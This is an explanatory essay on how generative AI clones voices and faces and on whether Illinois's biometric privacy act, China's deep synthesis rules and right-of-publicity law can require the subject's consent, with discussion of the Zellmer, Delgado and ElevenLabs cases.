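# Whether biometric consent laws can govern the cloning of voices and likenesses by generative AI

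## How voices and faces are cloned, and where the law asks for consent

Voice cloning uses a generative AI model to produce new speech in an identifiable person's voice. Face cloning uses one to produce new photographs or video of the person. The person being copied, called the subject, need not take part in making the clone or even know about it. Film companies use cloning to dub actors into other languages, and people who have lost their speech use it to get back something like their own voice. Fraudsters use it to impersonate relatives, executives and politicians.

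The earliest voice-cloning techniques needed a newly curated database of recordings for each voice, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Current systems need a few seconds of sound, which anyone can take from a video or a voicemail greeting. Several legal systems have responded by requiring the subject's consent, but at different moments: when biometric data is collected, when a voice or face is edited, or when the finished copy is used. How much these rules can do depends on who holds the person's data or the copy at each moment.

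### One recording, step by step

Take an hour-long podcast episode in which a Chicago radio host interviews a guest.

The podcast episode starts out as training material. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, needs an enormous amount of recorded speech. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 6.2 million hours, about seven centuries of continuous sound, which the San Francisco company Zyphra drew from podcasts, public-domain audiobooks, research collections, speech on the web and other sources. Software cuts each recording into stretches where somebody is talking. Several speech recognisers then transcribe each stretch independently, and the developer discards stretches whose transcripts differ too much. For a later and much smaller Zyphra model, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues,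 2026), software also identified which stretches of a recording came from the same speaker. None of this requires the host's name, because the software only has to recognise that the same voice recurs.

To train the model, the developer converts the sound into a string of codes, which the model has to predict from the transcript. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct codes slightly more likely. In nine out of ten examples, ZONOS3-Mini also received a second clip of the same speaker from the same recording. With the podcast, the model would receive a clip of the host at minute twelve and have to predict the host's speech at minute forty. A model can improve at this only by learning which features distinguish one voice from another, such as pitch, timbre and accent, and how those features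 affect the sound of any sentence. This gives the model a general ability to imitate voices, including those of people who were never in the training set.

Some months later, a stranger who wants to copy the host's voice cuts 20 seconds from the same episode and gives them to the model. That clip is the reference sample, the short recording or photograph that a user supplies so that a model can copy the person in it. Researchers call the method "zero-shot" cloning because the model needs no further training on the new voice.

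Most systems run the sample through a speaker encoder, a separate neural network that turns it into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that sums up how a particular voice sounds. Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, point out that most of these encoders come from speaker recognition, the technology behind the voice checks that some banks run on callers. Engineers train an encoder on recordings labelled by speaker, until two clips of one person give similar lists and clips of two people give dissimilar ones. The usual yardstick is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

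cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between two lists of numbers representing voices is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. A bank's system accepts the caller if this score clears a threshold. A cloning system uses the same kind of list to specify the voice it should produce.

ZONOS2 starts from an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers representing a voice sample. Clark and colleagues found that it encoded the sample's length, background noise, pauses and words as well as the voice. They therefore applied linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which recordings of different people vary most relative to recordings of the same person. The remaining 1,024 numbers, by construction, distinguish speakers. That matters in Illinois, where courts decide whether such data is a "voiceprint" by asking whether it could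 identify the speaker.

ZONOS3-Mini uses an embedding of only 192 numbers, and it can also work without one. In that case, the model takes the reference sample, converted into codes, and continues in the same voice. Nobody computes a separate embedding for the host, which could make a law that covers biometric data harder to apply.

The stranger now types a sentence. The model generates codes for it in the host's voice, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. On a Pixel 9 phone, ZONOS3-Mini starts producing speech in under 0.8 seconds. Zyphra has published the model and its code, so the stranger can do all of this on his own machine without going through a company. Finally, he publishes the clip by posting it on a platform or playing it over a telephone line.

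Faces are cloned in much the same way. A developer trains a model on pictures and video, and a user supplies a photograph. An encoder, often one from face recognition, extracts the features that distinguish the face, and the generator then draws it into a new scene. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a Stanford project's translation of draft Chinese rules on AI-generated media, lists the main variants as generating a face, substituting one for another, editing personal characteristics, and manipulating expression or posture. Substitution, or face swapping, involves two people, the one whose face is inserted and the one whose face is replaced.

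### How much audio a clone needs and how close it comes

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes openly released models from Alibaba's Qwen team that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, after training on more than five million hours of speech. Longer samples improve the clone up to a point. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish system, reports that similarity to the speaker rose from 0.56 with a 5-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With 60 seconds, the generated speech degraded badly, with a character error rate of 47%. That test covered only four speakers, but it fits the general picture that anyone who has been recorded speaking in public has already supplied enough audio for a clone.

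Automated measures and human listeners differ on how good the clones are. On a similarity scale that runs to 100, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2 when the model worked from an embedding and 69.8 when it worked from the raw sample. Genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. The embedding-based clones scored higher than the genuine recordings, most likely because a clone reproduces the voice as it sounded on one occasion, while recordings of a real speaker vary with mood, microphone and time of day. Late in training, Zyphra also rewarded the model for raising this score, though that stage added less than two points.

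In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using two recorded responses from each, and played pairs of clips to 304 people. The median listener judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two genuine recordings of one speaker and 11% for two similar-sounding strangers.

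Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found a lower match rate in a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a different commercial cloning system. Listeners matched a clone to its source in only 59% of responses. But they matched two genuine recordings of one person just 69% of the time, probably because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, and they judged different speakers of similar background to be the same person 26% of the time. The two experiments nearly agree when compared with their baselines. The match rate for clones was about four fifths of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for the same speaker in the first experiment, and about three quarters in the second. This comparison is rough, since one study gives medians and the other averages. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener could not name the speaker, so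 a spouse or a colleague might do better.

The average also includes many failures. For 26% of the clone pairs, most of Tang and Groh's listeners heard two different people. A rule about collecting voice data applies however poor the clone is, because the collection has already happened, but a rule about using someone's identity presumably applies only if the audience recognises the person.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference too small to be meaningful. The experimenters had removed breaths and noise from both sets, which took away some of the clues. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, paired Qwen3-TTS clones with genuine meeting recordings and left the noise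 in. Listeners picked the clone as the real voice in 27% to 36% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence is thin because there were only three listeners, but they gave sensible reasons for their choices. They said the clones lacked background chatter and kept too steady a pace.

### The people involved

The podcast host has been copied in two senses, and the law may treat each differently. She is a training subject because she is one of the many people whose recordings were used to train the model. She is also a reference subject because a user supplied a sample of her voice to be cloned. Most training subjects will never hear a clone of themselves, and the model can clone most reference subjects without having trained on their recordings.

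Services may treat reference subjects, whose voices are cloned from an uploaded sample, very differently from people whose recordings are used for training. *Complaint* (2026), which the Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy filed for seven Illinois journalists and narrators, alleges that ElevenLabs makes users accept its terms of service before uploading their own voices but has no equivalent step for people whose recordings it took for training. The terms don't secure every reference subject's consent either, because a user who uploads 20 seconds of someone else's voice accepts them in that person's place.

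Cloning involves a subject, a developer, a user and a platform that carries the result. All four appear in a case from January 2024, when tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the calls, and a magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs' software. Lingo Telecom was the platform that transmitted the calls. Kramer was fined $6 million and Lingo $1 million. Prosecutors charged Kramer with offences including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, which concern the deception and do not depend on whether Biden had agreed to the copying of his voice.

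### Where consent enters

Three bodies of law do make consent the point, each at its own step.

| Regime | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) | Collection, whether from training recordings or from a reference sample | A private company must give written notice and obtain a written release, meaning informed written consent, before it collects a person's voiceprint. |
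| China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023 | Generation | A service that offers significant editing of faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person they edit and obtain that person's separate consent, given specifically for this purpose. |
| Right of publicity, under the law of many US states | Publication | Anyone who makes commercial use of a person's identity, which in many states includes the voice, needs that person's permission. |

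A consent rule works only if someone can identify the subject, someone asks for consent, the subject can refuse, and someone can enforce the refusal. Each legal regime should be judged by whether all four conditions can be met when generative AI is used.

Consent is hard to get at collection because there are so many speakers. Zyphra's models did not need speaker labels for the main part of their training, so a developer can process a voice without learning whose it is. Some speakers can still be identified, since podcast platforms usually display the host's name, as Loevy & Loevy stress on behalf of their clients. But a developer would have to find and write to every speaker, and a podcast guest, a caller to a phone-in show or a voice in the background of a web video may have no name attached.

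A generated clone copies one person, and the user usually knows who she is. The service doesn't know and has no way to contact her. China's rule therefore relies on the user to ask for her consent, but in abusive cases the user has the least reason to ask.

Once a clone of a host is published, she is easy to identify, since a clone is worth making only if people recognise her. She can object, but the copy already exists, and she may have trouble finding out who made it. If the maker ran an open model on his own laptop, only he could have asked for her consent beforehand.

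## When a recording becomes a voiceprint

Illinois's BIPA requires a developer to get the podcast host's written release before obtaining her voiceprint. It does not list recordings among the things it protects, so it does not require a release just to download her episode. The Act therefore applies to voice cloning only if a cloning model, or the software that prepares its training data, extracts something that counts as a voiceprint.

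### What the Act protects

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It excludes, among other things, photographs, writing samples, signatures and descriptions of a person's height or eye colour. "Biometric information" is any information based on a person's biometric identifier and used to identify that person, whatever form a company keeps it in. It does not include information derived from anything on the exclusion list.

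The legislature never defined "voiceprint". It excluded photographs but did not mention audio recordings, which gives companies that clone faces an argument that companies that clone voices lack. A company whose encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers can argue that the list derives from an excluded item and so cannot be biometric information. The person photographed would then have to show that the list is itself a scan of face geometry.

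Judges have had to work out for themselves what counts as a voiceprint. One early case, *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), concerned a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by the compliance company Kaamel, summarises the ruling. The judge thought that pitch, volume, accent or speech pattern could not identify anyone on its own. But the plaintiff also alleged that the system took mechanical measurements of customers' voices and used them to recognise returning customers, and the judge held that this was enough for the claim to proceed. On Kaamel's reading, software that only works out what a customer ordered does not collect voiceprints just by doing so.

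### Zellmer and the numbers that named nobody

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took up a similar problem with faces in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The plaintiff, Clayton Zellmer, had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for the people in a picture. The software found each face, cropped and straightened it, and converted it into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face signature. It then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. It deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

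The trial judge had ruled for Meta on the ground that no company could get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who have no relationship with the company, however hard they are to reach. That part of the ruling helps people whose data is used to train a model, most of whom have never dealt with its developer.

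Meta won anyway, because the judges held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone. They rejected Zellmer's argument that any scan of face geometry qualified because the statute lists such scans, reasoning that being on the list was necessary but not sufficient. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and on the neighbouring definitions, which also concern data that can identify a person. They also cited *Bond v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman who had smeared an irritant on her rival's door knob as a user of chemical weapons, although the statutory definition was broad enough to cover the irritant.

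The evidence on identification was one-sided in Facebook's favor. Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager, declared that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that non-users' faces were anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict a person's age and gender. The judges noted that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

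The result protects cloning companies less than it seems to. Facebook computed face signatures to identify people, and a signature could identify a user whose template Facebook had stored. Zellmer's signature could not identify him because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with. So whether a list of numbers can identify someone depends partly on what other data its holder has. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the same court had already let users sue over the templates themselves.

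The judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them and left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collection. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, adds that the Ninth Circuit, which sits in California, is not normally the leading authority on an Illinois statute. If other courts disagree with it, he expects that the Illinois Supreme Court or the US Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

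### Delgado and the capability test

The main test of these ideas for voices is a lawsuit that Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, filed against Meta in 2023. She had dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Facebook and Messenger, and she alleged that Meta took her voiceprint without a release. Judge Susan Illston, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, has ruled on the meaning of "voiceprint" at three stages of the case.

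The first ruling came in February 2024, four months before *Zellmer*. Meta asked Illston to dismiss the suit because Delgado had described only recordings and had not alleged that Meta identified her by voice. Illston followed several Illinois trial courts that had defined a voiceprint as data that is unique to a person and could identify them (Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Under that definition, Delgado did not have to show that Meta had identified her by voice.

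Delgado's evidence at this point was circumstantial. Meta held a patent on recognising users by voice. In one of its examples, a media device in a woman's home recognises a visiting friend by her voiceprint and their social-network connection, then chooses advertisements for both of them. Meta's privacy notice also mentioned voice recordings that "may be used to identify you". Meta objected that owning a patent does not prove that a company uses the invention. Illston agreed that the question was fair but left it for later. Because Delgado had alleged more than the collection of recordings, Illston did not have to decide whether a recording alone could be a voiceprint.

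By the second ruling, in January 2025, both sides were relying on *Zellmer* but disagreed about what Meta had to disclose. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do with voice data as well as what it had done. Meta had limited its answers to technology already set up to process the voices of Illinois users on Facebook or Messenger. It argued that BIPA did not cover a company's ability to create new data from a recording and use that data to identify someone. Illston stressed in the Northern District of California's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025) that the Ninth Circuit had ruled in *Zellmer* only after fully examining how face signatures worked. She called capability "a fundamental issue to be explored in discovery" and ordered Meta to answer without the limits.

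Illston denied Meta summary judgment in May 2026, so the claim can go to trial. Her central point, quoted by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, was that the claim doesn't depend on whether Meta identified Delgado from her voice, since "BIPA applies if it could". The Ninth Circuit had used those words to describe an Illinois case about Apple's photo software. Delgado's evidence now included systems that linked recordings to user accounts and others that matched data to people by probability. Kaamel adds that she relied on expert opinions and Meta's own system records.

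Meta also argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a user deliberately records samples to register her voice under her name, as a bank's customers do. Illston rejected this because a company can connect a voice to a name in other ways. Her answer makes sense technically, since a voice message also supplies a sample and the account that sent it supplies the name.

However, Meta knows who sent a message from Delgado's account because she was logged in, and would know even if she had typed it. Her voice does not identify her in that situation. The link between her voice and her account matters under a voiceprint law only if Meta could then use her voice to recognise her elsewhere, for example in a recording from a friend's device.

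Reports of the ruling describe the disputed fact slightly differently. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) describes it as whether Meta can identify Delgado from her uploads, while Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* describes it as whether Meta obtained the recordings in a way capable of identifying her. A developer could lose under one version and win under the other, because the first concerns what the company is able to do and the second concerns the data and how the company got it.

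Meta sought permission to appeal this issue immediately. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), it asked whether a recording becomes a voiceprint simply because its holder has the technical means to convert it into different data that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker. If so, the distinction between a recording and a voiceprint nearly disappears, since anyone can download a speaker encoder. Illston refused in July, holding that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

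The firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes Illston as declining to "precisely delineate" when voice data turns from a mere recording into a voiceprint, and advises employers to be cautious. Illston ruled only that a jury could reasonably find for Delgado, who still has to prove her case.

### What it takes to identify a speaker

A small example shows what "could identify" involves. All the numbers in it are invented, and the lists have three entries where real speaker embeddings have hundreds. Suppose an encoder turns a clip from the host's podcast into (2, 1, 2) and a voicemail she left at a shop into (2, 2, 1). It turns a clip of another woman into (1, −2, 2). Each list has length 3, since the squares of its entries add up to 9. The cosine similarities are:

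- podcast and voicemail: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- podcast and other woman: (2×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44

With a threshold of 0.70, the software would attribute the voicemail to the podcast host and reject the other woman. The podcast clip has the host's name attached, so the shop now knows who called. Without a named clip, the shop could not learn anything about who the caller was from the list (2, 2, 1). Zellmer was in that position because Facebook had no template of him.

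Real encoders make few mistakes on a single comparison. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck introduced the widely used ECAPA-TDNN encoder in 2020 and reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a standard test built from celebrity interviews. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the software accepts the wrong speaker as often as it rejects the right one. It rose to 2.12% on a harder version of the test that compared only speakers of the same gender and nationality.

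The same accuracy produces many more false matches in a large search. Suppose a company compares the voicemail with named samples from a million people, using a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.87% of strangers. About 8,700 strangers would pass along with the host. If the company had reason to think the caller was one of 200 people, fewer than two strangers would pass. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches in both searches but would miss the host more often.

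A voice embedding can be good evidence of identity among a few hundred candidates and weak evidence among millions. Facebook's software similarly narrowed its search by checking only the uploader's friends. The capability test, as courts have stated it so far, does not specify how many candidates a company must be able to tell apart or how often it must be right, so an expert for either side could choose a group that suits their case.

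### Embeddings made for cloning

The strongest argument that a cloning service collects voiceprints is based on the embedding it computes from a reference sample. Most of these embeddings come from speaker-recognition encoders, so a developer would have trouble claiming that the embeddings cannot distinguish people.

McCoy's declaration that nobody could work back from a face signature to the face would also be hard to repeat for a voice embedding. A voice-cloning model takes an embedding and produces speech that listeners often accept as the same person's. Anyone with the model can therefore use the embedding to recover something close to the voice, even though the embedding does not contain the recording.

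The remaining defence is that the service doesn't know whose voice it has, for example because a stranger uploaded 20 seconds of audio under a meaningless file name. This defence could defeat a claim if the service has nothing to match the embedding against, as in *Zellmer*. It is weaker if the user saves the clone under the host's name, or if the host has an account with the service. Under the broadest reading of *Delgado*, it might also fail if the service could easily find a named sample elsewhere.

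It is harder to decide whether a recording has become a voiceprint when the model skips the embedding, as ZONOS3-Mini can. The speaker's features then exist only as temporary values inside the model while it generates speech. On a narrow reading of BIPA, the service has collected only a recording. If the ability to create identifying data is enough for BIPA to apply, the service is covered anyway, because it could run the sample through an encoder. The Ninth Circuit's open question about data that exists for a fraction of a second would then matter less.

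### Training and model weights

Training is more contentious because it involves far more people and leaves no obvious file for each of them. In their suit against ElevenLabs, Loevy & Loevy claim that training necessarily extracts representations of individual speakers. They say these could be an embedding for each recording, an encoder that produces embeddings on demand, an internal "speaker space" learned from the whole collection, or information spread through the model's parameters. They argue that the data's legal status depends on its function, whatever engineers call it.

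The lawyers support this with ElevenLabs' documents. A privacy notice describes analysing speech "to formulate a distinct voice model", and the company accepts in its privacy policy that some laws may treat users' voice data as biometric. One of its customers, I-CAR, uses the word "voiceprint" for the process in its own policy. These statements are useful evidence about cloning from a sample, but weaker evidence about training. The lawyers say training involves the same kind of processing, but only ElevenLabs knows the details.

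The complaint also cites ElevenLabs' licensing marketplace for celebrity voices as proof that the company can identify particular speakers within its models. The marketplace doesn't prove this, because running one requires only a record of which saved voice belongs to which celebrity.

Developers could reply in several ways, some much stronger than others. The weakest reply is that they train models to produce speech and have no interest in identifying anyone. The Ninth Circuit and Illston both asked what the data could do, so this reply will not help if the data can identify people.

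A better reply is that nothing links the training data to a name. A developer can train largely without speaker labels, as Zyphra did, and delete the record of where each clip came from once training begins. But many developers would have reason to keep that record, so they can check for duplicates or remove a recording after a complaint. If a developer stores a podcast's web address with the clip, finding the host's name takes a minute.

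A developer might make speaker embeddings while preparing the data, even if the finished model never uses any. Software that works out which stretches of a podcast belong to the same speaker commonly computes an embedding for each stretch and compares them. It is doubtful that grouping clips as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" amounts to identification if the labels apply only within one episode. That claim is more plausible if the software tracks the host across her whole series, especially if the series title includes her name.

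The best reply about the finished model is that every training clip adjusts the same shared parameters, so nobody can pick out the ones that represent the host. Kaamel therefore distinguishes parameters that capture general patterns of speech from a stored template of one person's voice. This reply is persuasive for most training subjects, because each contributes a tiny share of the data.

In zero-shot cloning, the reference sample supplies the host's vocal features, so a good clone does not prove that the model's weights contain her voiceprint. Better evidence would come from comparing the model's clones of her with its clones of similar speakers outside the training set. If the clones of her were markedly better, the weights probably retained something specific to her voice. It would be stronger evidence still if the model could produce her voice without any sample.

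Two voice actors made roughly that allegation against ElevenLabs in *Vacker v. Eleven Labs*, a 2024 suit that Loevy & Loevy cite. They claimed that the company built two of its default voices, "Bella" and "Adam", from their audiobook recordings. A stock voice that reproduces one actor on request looks much more like a stored template than the general abilities of a model trained on millions of hours of speech. The parties settled in August 2025 without a ruling on the point.

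Proving any of this requires access to the developer's records, and searching them could itself help the plaintiff. If the host supplies a recording and the developer uses an encoder to look for her voice in its training clips, a match shows that her recordings were there and that the company could pick her out by voice. A developer that keeps such a search tool to honour deletion requests may be creating evidence against itself.

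No court has yet decided whether an embedding made for cloning is a voiceprint, whether training extracts one, or whether model weights can contain one. The pending suits over training may not settle these questions soon. In the summer of 2026, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss claims by narrators and others (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). According to Kaamel, both companies argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that their particular recordings were in the training data. Google also argues that realistic speech does not prove that the company made voiceprints, and that nobody claims to recognise a plaintiff in its artificial voices. A judge who accepts the first argument could dismiss the claims without deciding what training extracts.

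## The Illinois consent rule and the suits over training data

If a court decides that training a voice model extracts voiceprints, the developer has to comply with section 15 of BIPA. That section imposes five duties on any private entity that handles biometric data, one of which is to obtain consent. A "private entity" can be a single individual, so the duties as written also bind the stranger who clones the podcast host's voice on a laptop.

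### The five duties

Section 15(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Retention; collection; disclosure; destruction* requires anyone who possesses biometric data to publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying it. The deadline is when the company achieves its initial purpose in collecting the data or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The podcast host has never interacted with the developer, so her deadline depends only on the purpose. If the purpose was to train one model, the developer should destroy any speaker embeddings when training ends. A developer might reply that its purpose is to run a voice business, which has no end date.

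Under the consent rule, section 15(b), before a company collects, buys or otherwise obtains a voiceprint, it must tell the subject so in writing, state the specific purpose and the length of time involved, and receive a written release from the subject or her legal representative. Since August 2024 the Act has expressly accepted electronic signatures, so a web form can be enough. A developer can't simply announce its plans and let people opt out, because silence doesn't count as a release. It also can't avoid the rule by buying voiceprints from a data broker.

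Section 15(c) forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric data, even if that person consents. Read literally, it would stop the host from licensing her own voiceprint to a cloning service for a share of the revenue. A judge could avoid that odd result by holding that the ban covers trade in the voiceprint itself and not the sale of speech made with it. But that reading would also protect developers from Section 15(c) claims by people who never consented.

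Section 15(d) lets a company disclose biometric data only if the subject consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the subject requested, or if a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. This matters most to developers that publish their models, as Zyphra and Alibaba do. If a model's weights contain voiceprints, publishing the weights gives the voiceprints to everyone who downloads the file, and the developer can't get them back.

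The last duty, in section 15(e), is to protect biometric data with reasonable care by the standards of the company's industry, and at least as well as the company protects its other confidential and sensitive information.

### Why people sue in Illinois

Other states protect voiceprints too. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) points out that a Texas statute lists them. Texas has used that statute to obtain $1.4 billion from Meta and $1.375 billion from Google, both more than any BIPA settlement. But only the Texas attorney general can enforce it, so a podcast host in Dallas would have to persuade the attorney general to take up her case.

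In Illinois she can sue for herself and ask for fixed damages, an injunction and her lawyers' fees. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that she doesn't need to show any harm beyond the violation of her rights under the Act. She can also sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes the case worth a law firm's time.

Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that thousands of BIPA suits have been filed over the past decade or so, most of them about the fingerprint scanners that employees use to clock in. The first settlement of a voiceprint case came in early 2023, when Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers, or about $900 each before legal fees. The workers said the company had used their voiceprints to verify their identities.

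Meisel adds that the supply of such cases began to shrink as companies adopted policies to comply with the Act. So the consent rule can change behaviour, but employers were well placed to comply because they know all their workers by name and can hand each of them a form on the first day. Lawyers looking for new cases have turned to AI companies, which usually have a much more distant relationship with the people they record.

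### The musicians' suits

An early attempt to apply BIPA to the training of generative AI concerned faces. Tyrone Brantley sued Prisma Labs, whose Lensa app turns selfies into drawings, alleging that it took his biometric data from LAION-5B, a large image collection, to train its system. According to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024), a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case in August 2024 because Brantley lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction.

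In October 2025, independent musicians began suing Suno and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio. Both companies sell software that generates songs, often with singing. By late May 2026 there were also suits against Google and the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, according to *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI litigation. The musicians allege that the companies trained on their recordings without permission and violated BIPA in doing so.

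These four suits combine biometric claims with copyright claims, unlike the other suits on the map. Chat GPT Is Eating the World expects the defendants to argue that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois claims. Copyright law overrides a state-law claim when that claim protects essentially the same right as copyright. A music company could argue that a musician who objects to the copying of a song to train a model is making a copyright complaint, whatever statute the musician cites.

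The musicians' best reply is that copyright law and the Illinois consent rule often protect different people. A record label may own a recording, but only the singer could be identified by the voice on it. The plaintiffs in the Suno case, for example, are nine people and a company, Attack the Sound LLC, which can own songs but cannot have a voiceprint and so presumably relies on copyright.

In January, Suno (2026) asked Judge Andrea Wood to dismiss the case or transfer it to another court. It argued that the Illinois court had no jurisdiction over the company.

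### The nine suits of May 2026

Loevy & Loevy filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court between 11 and 13 May 2026, against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The same seven Illinois residents bring most of the suits, but one of them, the podcaster Alison Flowers, is not a plaintiff in those against Amazon and Apple. None of the companies answered Meisel's request for comment.

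The plaintiffs in each suit make the same basic allegation, that the company took their published recordings, extracted voiceprints from them and trained commercial voice models on the results. The evidence depends on how much each company has published about its work. Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet Complaint* (2026) relies on Google's own research papers. Google's engineers wrote that the codes they convert sound into capture details such as "speaker characteristics or recording conditions". Google also offers a cloning product that turns a customer's sample into what it calls a voice cloning key. The lawyers infer from this that Google processed the plaintiffs' recordings in the same way when it trained the models behind Gemini Live, NotebookLM and YouTube's automatic dubbing. The inference is plausible for the codes, which any model of this type needs, but it is less clear that training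 would involve making a separate key for each speaker.

### The case against ElevenLabs

Loevy & Loevy's *Amer v. Eleven Labs Complaint* (2026) shows in detail how the plaintiffs' theory works. Carol Marin spent five decades in Chicago broadcast journalism, and Philip Rogers spent four. Yohance Lacour, Alison Flowers and Robin Amer make investigative podcasts, and Lacour's won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. Lindsey Dorcus has narrated more than 200 audiobooks from a home studio, and Victoria Nassif specialises in Arabic-accented narration. All seven have published many hours of clean, professional speech under their own names, which is the material voice-model developers most want.

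The plaintiffs say that ElevenLabs took their recordings from podcast, audiobook and video platforms before and after it launched in January 2023. They can't name a particular recording that it used. They infer that it used theirs because it needs long stretches of clear speech by one person and hasn't said where it got them. They contrast this silence with the company's August 2025 advertising of its music model as "trained on licensed data". The contrast is suggestive, but a company might also keep its sources secret from competitors.

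The plaintiffs accuse ElevenLabs of violating all five duties.

| Duty | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Retention policy, 15(a) | ElevenLabs promises to delete biometric data no later than three years after its relationship with a user ends. The plaintiffs never had a relationship with it, and it has no published policy for people like them. |
| Written release, 15(b) | ElevenLabs told the plaintiffs nothing and asked them for nothing. |
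| Ban on profiting, 15(c) | ElevenLabs earns money from the voiceprints through subscriptions, fees from software developers, audiobook production, voice agents, dubbing and the licensing of celebrity voices. |
| Limits on disclosure, 15(d) | ElevenLabs sent models that contain the voiceprints to affiliates, suppliers and business customers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. |
| Security, 15(e) | ElevenLabs offers its enterprise customers a mode in which it does not retain their data, but gives the plaintiffs' voiceprints no comparable protection. |

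The consent claim could succeed if ElevenLabs computed an identifying speaker embedding for Marin while sorting its training clips, even if it deleted the embedding the next day and the finished model retained nothing specific to her. The profit and disclosure claims are much harder to sustain unless the models themselves contain voiceprints, because the models are what ElevenLabs sells and sends abroad.

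The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose voice was recorded in Illinois and whose voiceprint ElevenLabs obtained from the recordings. They estimate that this group includes hundreds of thousands of people, including podcast guests, witnesses, public officials and callers to radio shows. They also bring claims under other Illinois laws, including the Right of Publicity Act, and ask the court to order the company to destroy or retrain its models.

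### Why terms of service don't reach the speakers

ElevenLabs asks users for permission through its terms of service, and it asks celebrities such as Michael Caine, and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing, to approve each commercial use of their voices in its Iconic Marketplace. The plaintiffs went through neither process.

Terms of service are a contract, so they bind the people who accept them. Marin never opened an account, uploaded a recording or heard from the company. BIPA also requires the release to come from the subject of the data or someone with legal authority to act for them, so neither a stranger who uploads an interview with Marin nor the archive that hosts it can sign for her.

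Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (2026) reports that Google, in its defence, told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content. A licence from whoever uploaded a video can cover the recording, but the people who speak in it may not have agreed to anything. A publisher that owns one of Dorcus's audiobooks could license the recording to Google without any right to release her voiceprint.

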